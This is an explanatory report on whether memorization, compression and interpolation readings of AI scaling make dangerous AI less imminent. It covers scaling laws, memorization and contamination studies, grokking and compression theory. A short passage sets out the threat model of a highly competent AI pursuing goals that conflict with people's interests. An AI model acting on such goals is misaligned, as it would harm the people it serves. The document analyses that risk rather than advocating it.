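# Memorization, compression and interpolation: whether deflationary readings of AI scaling make dangerous AI less imminent

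## The argument from scaling curves to dangerous AI, and three doubts about it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called parameters, and by 2022 the largest models had more than 500 billion of them. The parameters start out random. Training goes through a huge body of text in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable.

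Developers call this first stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training procedure adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Developers use this to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Since the start of 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from making models larger.

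Researchers measure these models by their loss and by their benchmark scores, and much of the dispute is about the gap between the two. Loss is the average surprise per token, where surprise is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat (logarithms to base 2 give bits). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95 nats. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four answers to each, so blind guessing earns 25%.

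### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its computing power. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude. The form in widest use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at the laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the following formula to the results:

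loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters only approximates the perfect predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for finite data, since training makes a limited number of adjustments on a limited sample. The exponents a and b determine how fast each penalty shrinks as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

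The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For the parameters, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. For the data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. Adding both results to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token. The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about as much computing power to train, and with a hypothetical model that has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

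| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so the imaginary model needs a hundred times as much as Chinchilla. Its predicted loss is 0.12 nats lower, which raises the typical probability it gives the right token from about 14% to about 16%. We can't tell from the formula whether this improvement matters. Small differences in loss sometimes do. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. However, it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

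The constants are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents made the error worse. The correction barely changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla itself, which is now 1.97 nats. But because the floor is higher, the loss that more scale could still remove shrinks from about 0.25 nats to 0.16.

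Researchers have also disagreed about how to divide computing power between model size and training data. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the unreliability of fits to small models to poor tuning of the training settings. They found no visible law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but trying 256 gave them an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters. The regularity is therefore real,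 but extrapolating from it requires care.

### From the curve to danger

People who expect dangerous AI soon have often started from these curves. An early statement is Gwern Branwen's essay *scaling hypothesis* (2020), on which intelligence is a matter of simple units and learning algorithms at a large enough scale. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by the company that makes the Claude models, goes the whole way from curve to catastrophe. Scaling laws show that extra computation makes AI better across the board; on a simple extrapolation, AI might match or surpass people at most intellectual work within a decade; and nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well. The argument has four premises:

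1. Training loss keeps falling predictably with scale.
2. Falling loss brings general ability, that is, competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.
3. The ability needed to do great harm will arrive soon and at an affordable cost.
4. Systems with that ability are dangerous.

The curve supports only premise 1, because it measures loss rather than skill. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic describes the early work on scaling laws as a demonstration that AI gets smarter in a predictable way, but the formulas predicted loss. Even premise 1 assumes that the trend will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates its scenario of stalled progress with passenger aircraft, which got steadily faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots for practical reasons.

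One doubt about premise 2 comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, varied erratically, rose and fell, got worse, or showed no trend. This makes it hard to forecast a particular ability from the curve. It is weaker evidence against the abilities themselves, because large models can still do a task if they suddenly succeed where small models guess.

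There is also evidence that loss and ability are linked. Lourie and colleagues rely on a result by Mayilvahanan and others that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, whatever their size or design. This gives premise 2 some support, but the result compares existing models and does not show which abilities go with a loss that no model has yet reached.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) questioned how quickly models would become more intelligent with scale. nost accepted that loss would keep falling, and even that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, since the text includes textbooks of advanced mathematics and arguments between leading economists. But a noticeable gain in intelligence might take one order of magnitude more scale, or a hundred orders of magnitude. Most of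 the abilities that matter might even depend on the last sliver of loss above the floor, a difference too small to measure. The draft was unfinished, and nost no longer stood by all of it when posting it, but this objection still stands. Answering it requires looking at what the models do, because no formula for loss can settle it.

Premise 3 adds dates and money. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and it would be roughly 3,000 times as great by 2030 if that growth continued. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If each gain in ability takes more scale than enthusiasts suppose, it will also cost more, so doubts about premise 2 are also a reason to doubt premise 3.

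Premise 4 needs separate support, and Anthropic offers two arguments for it. First, a system more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. Second, very rapid progress might disrupt employment and the balance of power badly enough to be catastrophic, even if AI systems' goals did not conflict with people's interests.

### Could evidence refute the hypothesis?

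In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in computing power, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. A flattening curve would refute the weak version, but they think the strong version, which is the more interesting one, can't be refuted as its defenders state it. It doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so a believer can always wait for a larger model. The two versions are connected by what they call the compression hypothesis. It holds that to predict text it has never seen, a model has to find dense summaries of the patterns in its data, and that those summaries amount to a simulation of the world that produced the text. They add that tests designed for people may not measure the same faculty in a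 machine.

The complaint is fair when the prediction is only that unspecified abilities will appear at some point. Naming a test and a date solves this, and people had already done so for MMLU. On average, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla got 67.6% in March 2022, so the forecast was testable and turned out to be too low. A good score on one benchmark does not establish general ability. But if models merely memorize or interpolate, they should keep failing some tasks at any scale, and skeptics ought also to be able to name some of those tasks beforehand.

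### Three deflationary readings

On a deflationary reading, a model's successes show less general ability than they seem to. The three that matter here are all compatible with a falling loss curve.

The first doubt is that models memorize. On this reading, a model does well because it has stored information about particular training examples, rather than because it has found a rule that covers new ones. Scale would still help, since a larger model has more room for storage and a larger dataset gives it more to store, but high benchmark scores would mainly reflect the presence of the questions, or close relatives of them, in the training text. The runs behind the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues count against the simplest form of this view, because they made less than one full pass through the data. The model was therefore mostly predicting text it had not seen before, and a stored passage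 helps with a new one only where the two overlap.

Others describe a language model as a lossy compression of the internet, meaning a shorter encoding that permanently discards some of the text. On this view, the model's output is an approximate reconstruction of things people have written, with plausible filler where detail has been lost. Defenders of this view would expect loss to fall, because a model that predicts text better can also encode it in less space. But they deny that a better encoding of existing knowledge enables a system to produce knowledge that nobody has written down.

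Another doubt is that models only interpolate, meaning that they produce answers only for cases that lie between their training examples. Defenders of this claim have to specify what "between" means. If they are right, a model's abilities would be limited to what its training data cover. More data would help as long as it added new kinds of task. Once it stopped doing so, further scale would improve the model only at tasks it could already do.

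So all three doubts are about premise 2, especially its clause about unfamiliar tasks. They also weaken premise 3, because if every new ability needs its own stock of examples, AI would reach a dangerous level of ability later, at greater cost, or never. They don't affect premise 4, though whether a system has to be general to do serious harm is a separate question.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

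These doubts were already familiar in December 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set them against the case for scaling. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is written as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic.

The Skeptic and the Believer first disagree about data. The Skeptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 computing operations, which would require about 100,000 times more good text than exists, and argues that small gains in efficiency cannot close that gap. The Believer answers that models will generate their own training material. Once a model solves a hard problem even one time in a hundred, reinforcement learning can reward that success and build on it. The Skeptic objects that nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out those it already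 has.

The Believer points to consistent improvement on benchmarks across eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and to OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The Skeptic replies that many questions in the MMLU benchmark are trivia, such as who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born, so it is unsurprising that a program trained on the internet can answer them. GPT-4 completed only 1.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming changes, and Anthropic's Claude 2 completed 4.8%. Models of the time could also name Tom Cruise's mother but then fail to name her son.

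The third exchange is about understanding. The Believer argues that predicting the next paragraph of a book on evolution requires a grasp of evolution. The Believer also sees evidence of understanding in the fact that training on computer code improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language. The Skeptic replies that compression is not itself intelligence.

The Skeptic's point about MMLU was strong, because models can answer much of the benchmark by recall. The SWE-bench scores were weaker evidence, because a low score in 2023 fits a permanent limit and an early stage of progress equally well. Speaking for himself, Patel observed that one could explain GPT-4 as a kind of lookup table that would never generalize, but that none of the skeptics had proposed that explanation in advance. He also conceded that the theoretical reasons to expect scaling to keep working were unclear, and thought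 that models would be stuck if they could not learn from self-generated data.

The essay put the chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 70%, and the chance that the Skeptic was right about language models and everything like them at 30%. Models have changed greatly since the essay appeared, and a good part of the change came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, an approach its two characters disagreed about.

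## Memorization: how it is defined and how much of it models do

On the memorization reading, a model's good answers come mainly from stored training examples. To test this, researchers have to distinguish text a model has stored from text it could have predicted anyway. They use three measures, which can give very different results for the same passage.

### Three measures

Verbatim extraction is the most direct measure of memorization. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages from their own training data and checked whether the most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. By this test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training set, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile. Larger models memorized more, and passages with many copies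 in the data were easier to extract. In a sample weighted toward repeated passages, prompts of 50 tokens recovered 33% of the continuations, and prompts of 450 tokens recovered 65%. Any such figure is a lower bound, because some memorized text comes out only with the right prompt.

An exact match can also come from good prediction, since any competent model can continue a sequence of numbers. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A model of similar size trained on The Pile completed 40%, so most of its matches were memorization.

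Counterfactual memorization is how much more accurately a model predicts a document when it was trained on that document. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the same set of documents. For every document, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, so training on it raised accuracy on its tokens by 65 percentage points. A template notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because models trained without it were still trained on near-copies. A passage with many copies can therefore be easy to extract and still have a low counterfactual score.

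Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count only the information that a model holds about a text beyond what the general pattern explains. If a model correctly gives the 31 digits of 2^100, it may have stored them or worked them out, and only storage should count. They measure this in bits:

unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

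H is the length of the shortest encoding of the text x, given whatever follows the bar. The reference is a model that represents the general pattern. In practice, it is usually larger than the trained model and has seen much more training data. If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference alone and 30 bits with both models, the trained model has memorized 70 bits of it.

### How much a model can hold

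This definition makes it possible to measure a model's total capacity. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so every bit saved had to come from memorization. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token holds 11 bits of information and a 64-token string holds 704. The models stored small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total stored levelled off at a limit proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with a million parameters, that is roughly 5,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

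The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best way to store the strings, so their figure is a lower bound. Their largest model in this experiment had 20 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models relevant to this report.

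Even so, the result shows that at least one language model can't be a lookup table of its training data. Developers trained this model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Encoding the tokens at the loss predicted for Chinchilla in the previous section, 1.94 nats or 2.8 bits per token, would take more than 5 terabytes, about 1,500 times the model's capacity. Even if all 32 bits of every parameter stored text and did nothing else, the model would have room for less than 1% of the corpus.

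A model could still be a lookup table for selected parts of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It counted a 50-token continuation as memorized if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it exactly, which requires a typical probability of 87% for each token. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

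Selective storage is a serious worry for benchmarks because they are small. A set of 10,000 questions, each 100 tokens long, would take about 350 kilobytes to store at 2.8 bits per token, which is a ten-thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity.

The calculation also does not rule out stored templates, which are standard solutions into which a model inserts new names and numbers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses school mathematics problems as an example. A model that has seen three of them may need to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only have to complete a familiar pattern. Because a template covers new cases, storing one is a modest kind of generalization. The dispute is then about how far those cases can differ from the ones in training.

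Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text instead of random strings, after removing all duplicates. The models began to improve on unseen passages only once the data exceeded their capacity. One theory is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which produces general patterns. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their remaining correct completions came from prediction. But real training data contains duplicates, and popular books and benchmark questions are among the texts that people copy most.

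### Why storing rare cases helps

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often has to memorize examples to do well on new cases. Natural data has a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. Suppose a set of labeled photographs includes one picture of an unusual bird. Memorizing its label will help with later pictures if this kind of bird is just common enough to turn up once in a dataset of this size, but is useless if the bird is so rare that it never comes up again. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true, and it would lose the useful examples if it ignored all the rare ones, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

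Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are each the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest achievable.

Experiments support the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that image classifiers memorize training examples that significantly improve their accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of features. Feldman's own argument gives less support to premise 2, the claim that falling loss brings general ability, because it implies that memorizing a rare case helps with other cases of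 the same kind, not with unfamiliar tasks.

### From memorizing to a rule

A network can also start by memorizing and end up with a rule. The best understood case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on other examples for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds on those too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out exactly what such a network had learned.

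The task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 60 plus 70 is 17 because 130 is 17 past a full turn. The researchers trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right and almost none of the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then examined the parameters and found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles with the standard trigonometric formulas for sums, and gives each possible answer a score that is highest when its angle matches the total. It does this at five frequencies, and the five scores peak together only at the correct answer. To confirm this, they removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance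 fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

The change was more gradual than it looked. Training first produced a memorized solution. The rotation method then formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped only in the last stage, when weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the parameters, removed the memorized answers. For much of its training, then, the network would have looked like a pure memorizer on any test of unseen pairs, although it already contained part of the rule.

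According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, one explanation of grokking is that a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one compete, and weight decay favors the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted that networks could also revert from the rule to memorization. The review adds that grokking occurs beyond algorithmic tasks. Still, modular addition is an unusually favorable case, because it has one exact rule and the training set covers almost a third of all possible inputs. It shows that memorization can give way to a rule, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

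### Which documents influence an answer

For large models, researchers can look at the training data instead. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence, an estimate of how much less probable the model's answer would have been without that document.

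For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Gaps in the data don't fully explain these lower figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence. The influential documents tended to explain or carry out the same procedure with other numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, they included computer code and textbook formulas for calculating a slope.

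These models were therefore not looking up the answers to the mathematical questions. But a document that helped with one slope question also helped with others, and generally did not help with different kinds of problems. This is compatible with storing one procedure for each kind of task, as the template version of the memorization reading would predict. Ruis and colleagues also concede that they sampled only a small part of the training data and may have missed rare documents with much greater influence. They think this is unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, because the documents they did find were plainly relevant.

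### When the test is in the training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates scores because the model can recall answers instead of using the ability being tested. *Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes it from a milder problem, in which the training data contains many practice questions of the same kind but not the test questions themselves.

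When the training data is public, researchers can search it for the test questions. Otherwise they have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a method in which researchers hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. Leading commercial models restored missing options from MMLU, the exam benchmark, far more often than expected by chance.

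*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea, giving models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Problem set | Exact completions, Qwen | Exact completions, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
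| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Both sets on which Qwen scored zero appeared after its release. On MATH-500, it gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the problems after seeing only part of each question. The contamination had misled other researchers, who had reported that Qwen got better at mathematics even when reinforcement learning gave it random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with freshly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance.

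Another approach is to alter the questions. As *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains, a small edit that changes the meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons, while a model that relies on recall may still give the old one. A paraphrase should disrupt recall but not reasoning. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a contamination score for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K reached 78.1% in one small open model, compared with 1.3% in a baseline model. After a minimal change to the wording, the score was zero for every model tested. This is good evidence that the models had stored the original text, though a model can store a question and also be able to solve it.

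Contamination also affects the leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that experts had selected from the larger SWE-bench. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or of their original solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced details of the problem's text and the exact correction.

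In some cases, passing required this knowledge. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as stated.

However, the benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for unstated requirements. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, so the audit shows that the recent scores are unreliable but does not prove that they were too high overall. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro,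 on which contamination was rarer and no model reproduced a complete solution. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

### Recall in recent models

Memorization can also make a model do worse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less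 likely to solve the altered version.

The memorization reading predicts this pattern, and it appeared in all nine models, although the drop was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the rest. But the researchers asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none of the models used its extended reasoning mode. The result therefore applies to quick answers, and models might notice that the trick is missing if they could reason for longer.

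However, a model can score better after long reasoning because the reasoning helps it recall what it has memorized. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning improved answers to simple factual questions about as much as answers to multi-step questions. Most of the gain came from writing down related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve.

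*MemoReason* (2026) tested whether models skip the necessary steps and recall a memorized answer. In recent models, this was not the main way memory distorted reasoning, which counts against the idea that correct answers are mostly stored answers. It counts less against the template version, since the models that got the altered riddles wrong had often recognized a familiar form and applied the usual kind of solution.

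## Whether compressing the training data amounts to intelligence

The 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section can store less than 1% of its training text, so it must predict text well by using something far shorter than the text itself. Some researchers think that finding such short forms is most of intelligence, while others think it produces only a degraded copy of the text. Both sides accept that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task.

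### Why prediction is compression

A compressor saves space by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. The ideal code for a symbol of probability p has −log2 p bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose a message has three symbols, and a model assigns them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 as they come up. Their codes take 2, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. With a model that assigned each of them a probability of 1/2, the message would take only 3 bits.

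Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of the ideal length for the whole message. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol. In the example, that part is 1/4 wide. Dividing it again for the second symbol leaves a width of 1/8, and the third symbol leaves 1/64. Any number inside the final interval identifies the message, and writing one down takes about six binary digits. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the message exactly.

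The total of −log2 p over a text is also the model's loss on it, in bits, so training a model to predict also trains it to compress. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the compressed size depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. A compressor can also be used to predict. If adding a symbol would lengthen a compressed file by 3 bits, the compressor in effect gives that symbol a probability of 1/8. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, complete half-finished images, but the results were mostly noise.

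### Counting the size of the model

Delétang and colleagues also used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. LZMA2 is a stronger general-purpose compressor than gzip, PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
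|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images and speech better than the formats designed for them. But the receiver needs the model to decode the data, and Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Counting the model, the compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia is 140 times as large as the original. For any given amount of data, there is a model size beyond which a larger model increases the combined size of the model and the compressed data.

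The last column matters because a compressor could appear to compress well by storing a copy of the data in its decoder. Chinchilla does better by this measure on its own training text. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens take up roughly 5.6 terabytes at about four bytes per token. At the predicted loss of 2.8 bits per token, they would shrink to 490 gigabytes. Adding the model brings the total to 630 gigabytes, about 11% of the original.

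The sender can avoid transmitting the model's parameters. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which the sender encodes a batch of text with the untrained model, trains the model on that batch, encodes the next batch with the improved model, and so on. The receiver starts from the same untrained model, decodes each batch and repeats the training step. Only the training program and the codes have to be sent, and the total length of the codes is the loss added up over training. On this measure, a model with a low final loss is a good compressor only if it also learned quickly.

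### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression and ability go together, models that compress better should score better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), using 31 models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, where fewer bits mean better compression, on text recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Models' scores were typically about 3 percentage points away from the fitted line.

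Since the text was new, the models could not have compressed it well just by storing it. They could still have stored the benchmark questions, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models probably had. These models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a separate check suggested that they had trained on the questions. Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit for mathematics.

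The result only partly supports premise 2, that falling loss brings general ability. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, for example when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. A model's skill at compression therefore varies by subject, and the study provides little evidence about tasks unlike any text. Huang and colleagues also excluded models too weak to have acquired the abilities being tested. This may be why they found a much more regular relationship than Lourie and colleagues, who found smooth improvement on only 39% of tasks.

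### The shortest description

The theoretical case that compression yields intelligence rests on the principle of minimum description length. It holds that the best model M of some examples E is the one with the smallest total

L(M) + L(E | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(E | M) is the number needed to state the examples once the model is known. *MADIL* (2025) applies this to ARC-AGI, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each cell has one of ten colors, which takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, to state. Listing three output grids of ten by ten cells takes about 1,000 bits. If every output is the mirror image of its input, and stating this rule takes 30 bits, then the outputs need no further bits, and the rule also gives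 the answer for a new grid, which the list can't.

Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to all prediction in 1964. His ideal predictor combines the predictions of every possible program, weighting an n-bit program by 2^−n, so short programs count most. However long the data, it needs at most n more bits to encode them than any given n-bit program does. If a 1,000-bit program captures the rule behind some data, the predictor uses at most 1,000 extra bits before it predicts about as well as the rule does. No computer can do the full calculation, but real systems can approximate it. Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, on the premise that compression and intelligence are equivalent.

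This theory does not fully apply to language models, for two reasons. First, Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a predictor has no goals, so something else has to choose actions. Second, and more importantly, the guarantee holds for a search through all programs, whereas training adjusts a single network in small steps and may never find a rule that saves few bits. A rule that saves 10 bits on one token in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token, and a rule of great scientific importance could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

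### Solving puzzles by compression

CompressARC directly tests the theory because its only training data is the puzzle it is solving. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) explain that it starts each puzzle with a new random network of 76,000 parameters. The network turns a block of numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training then minimizes the bits needed to specify the block of numbers plus the bits needed to correct mistakes in the known grids. Nothing constrains the missing grid, so the network fills in whatever the short description implies.

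With about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. An ordinary network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75%. In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the color of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on. Liao and Gu found that most of the trained block of numbers for this puzzle held no information. What remained included the positions of the lines and a table matching each direction to a color, so the compression had extracted the puzzle's rule.

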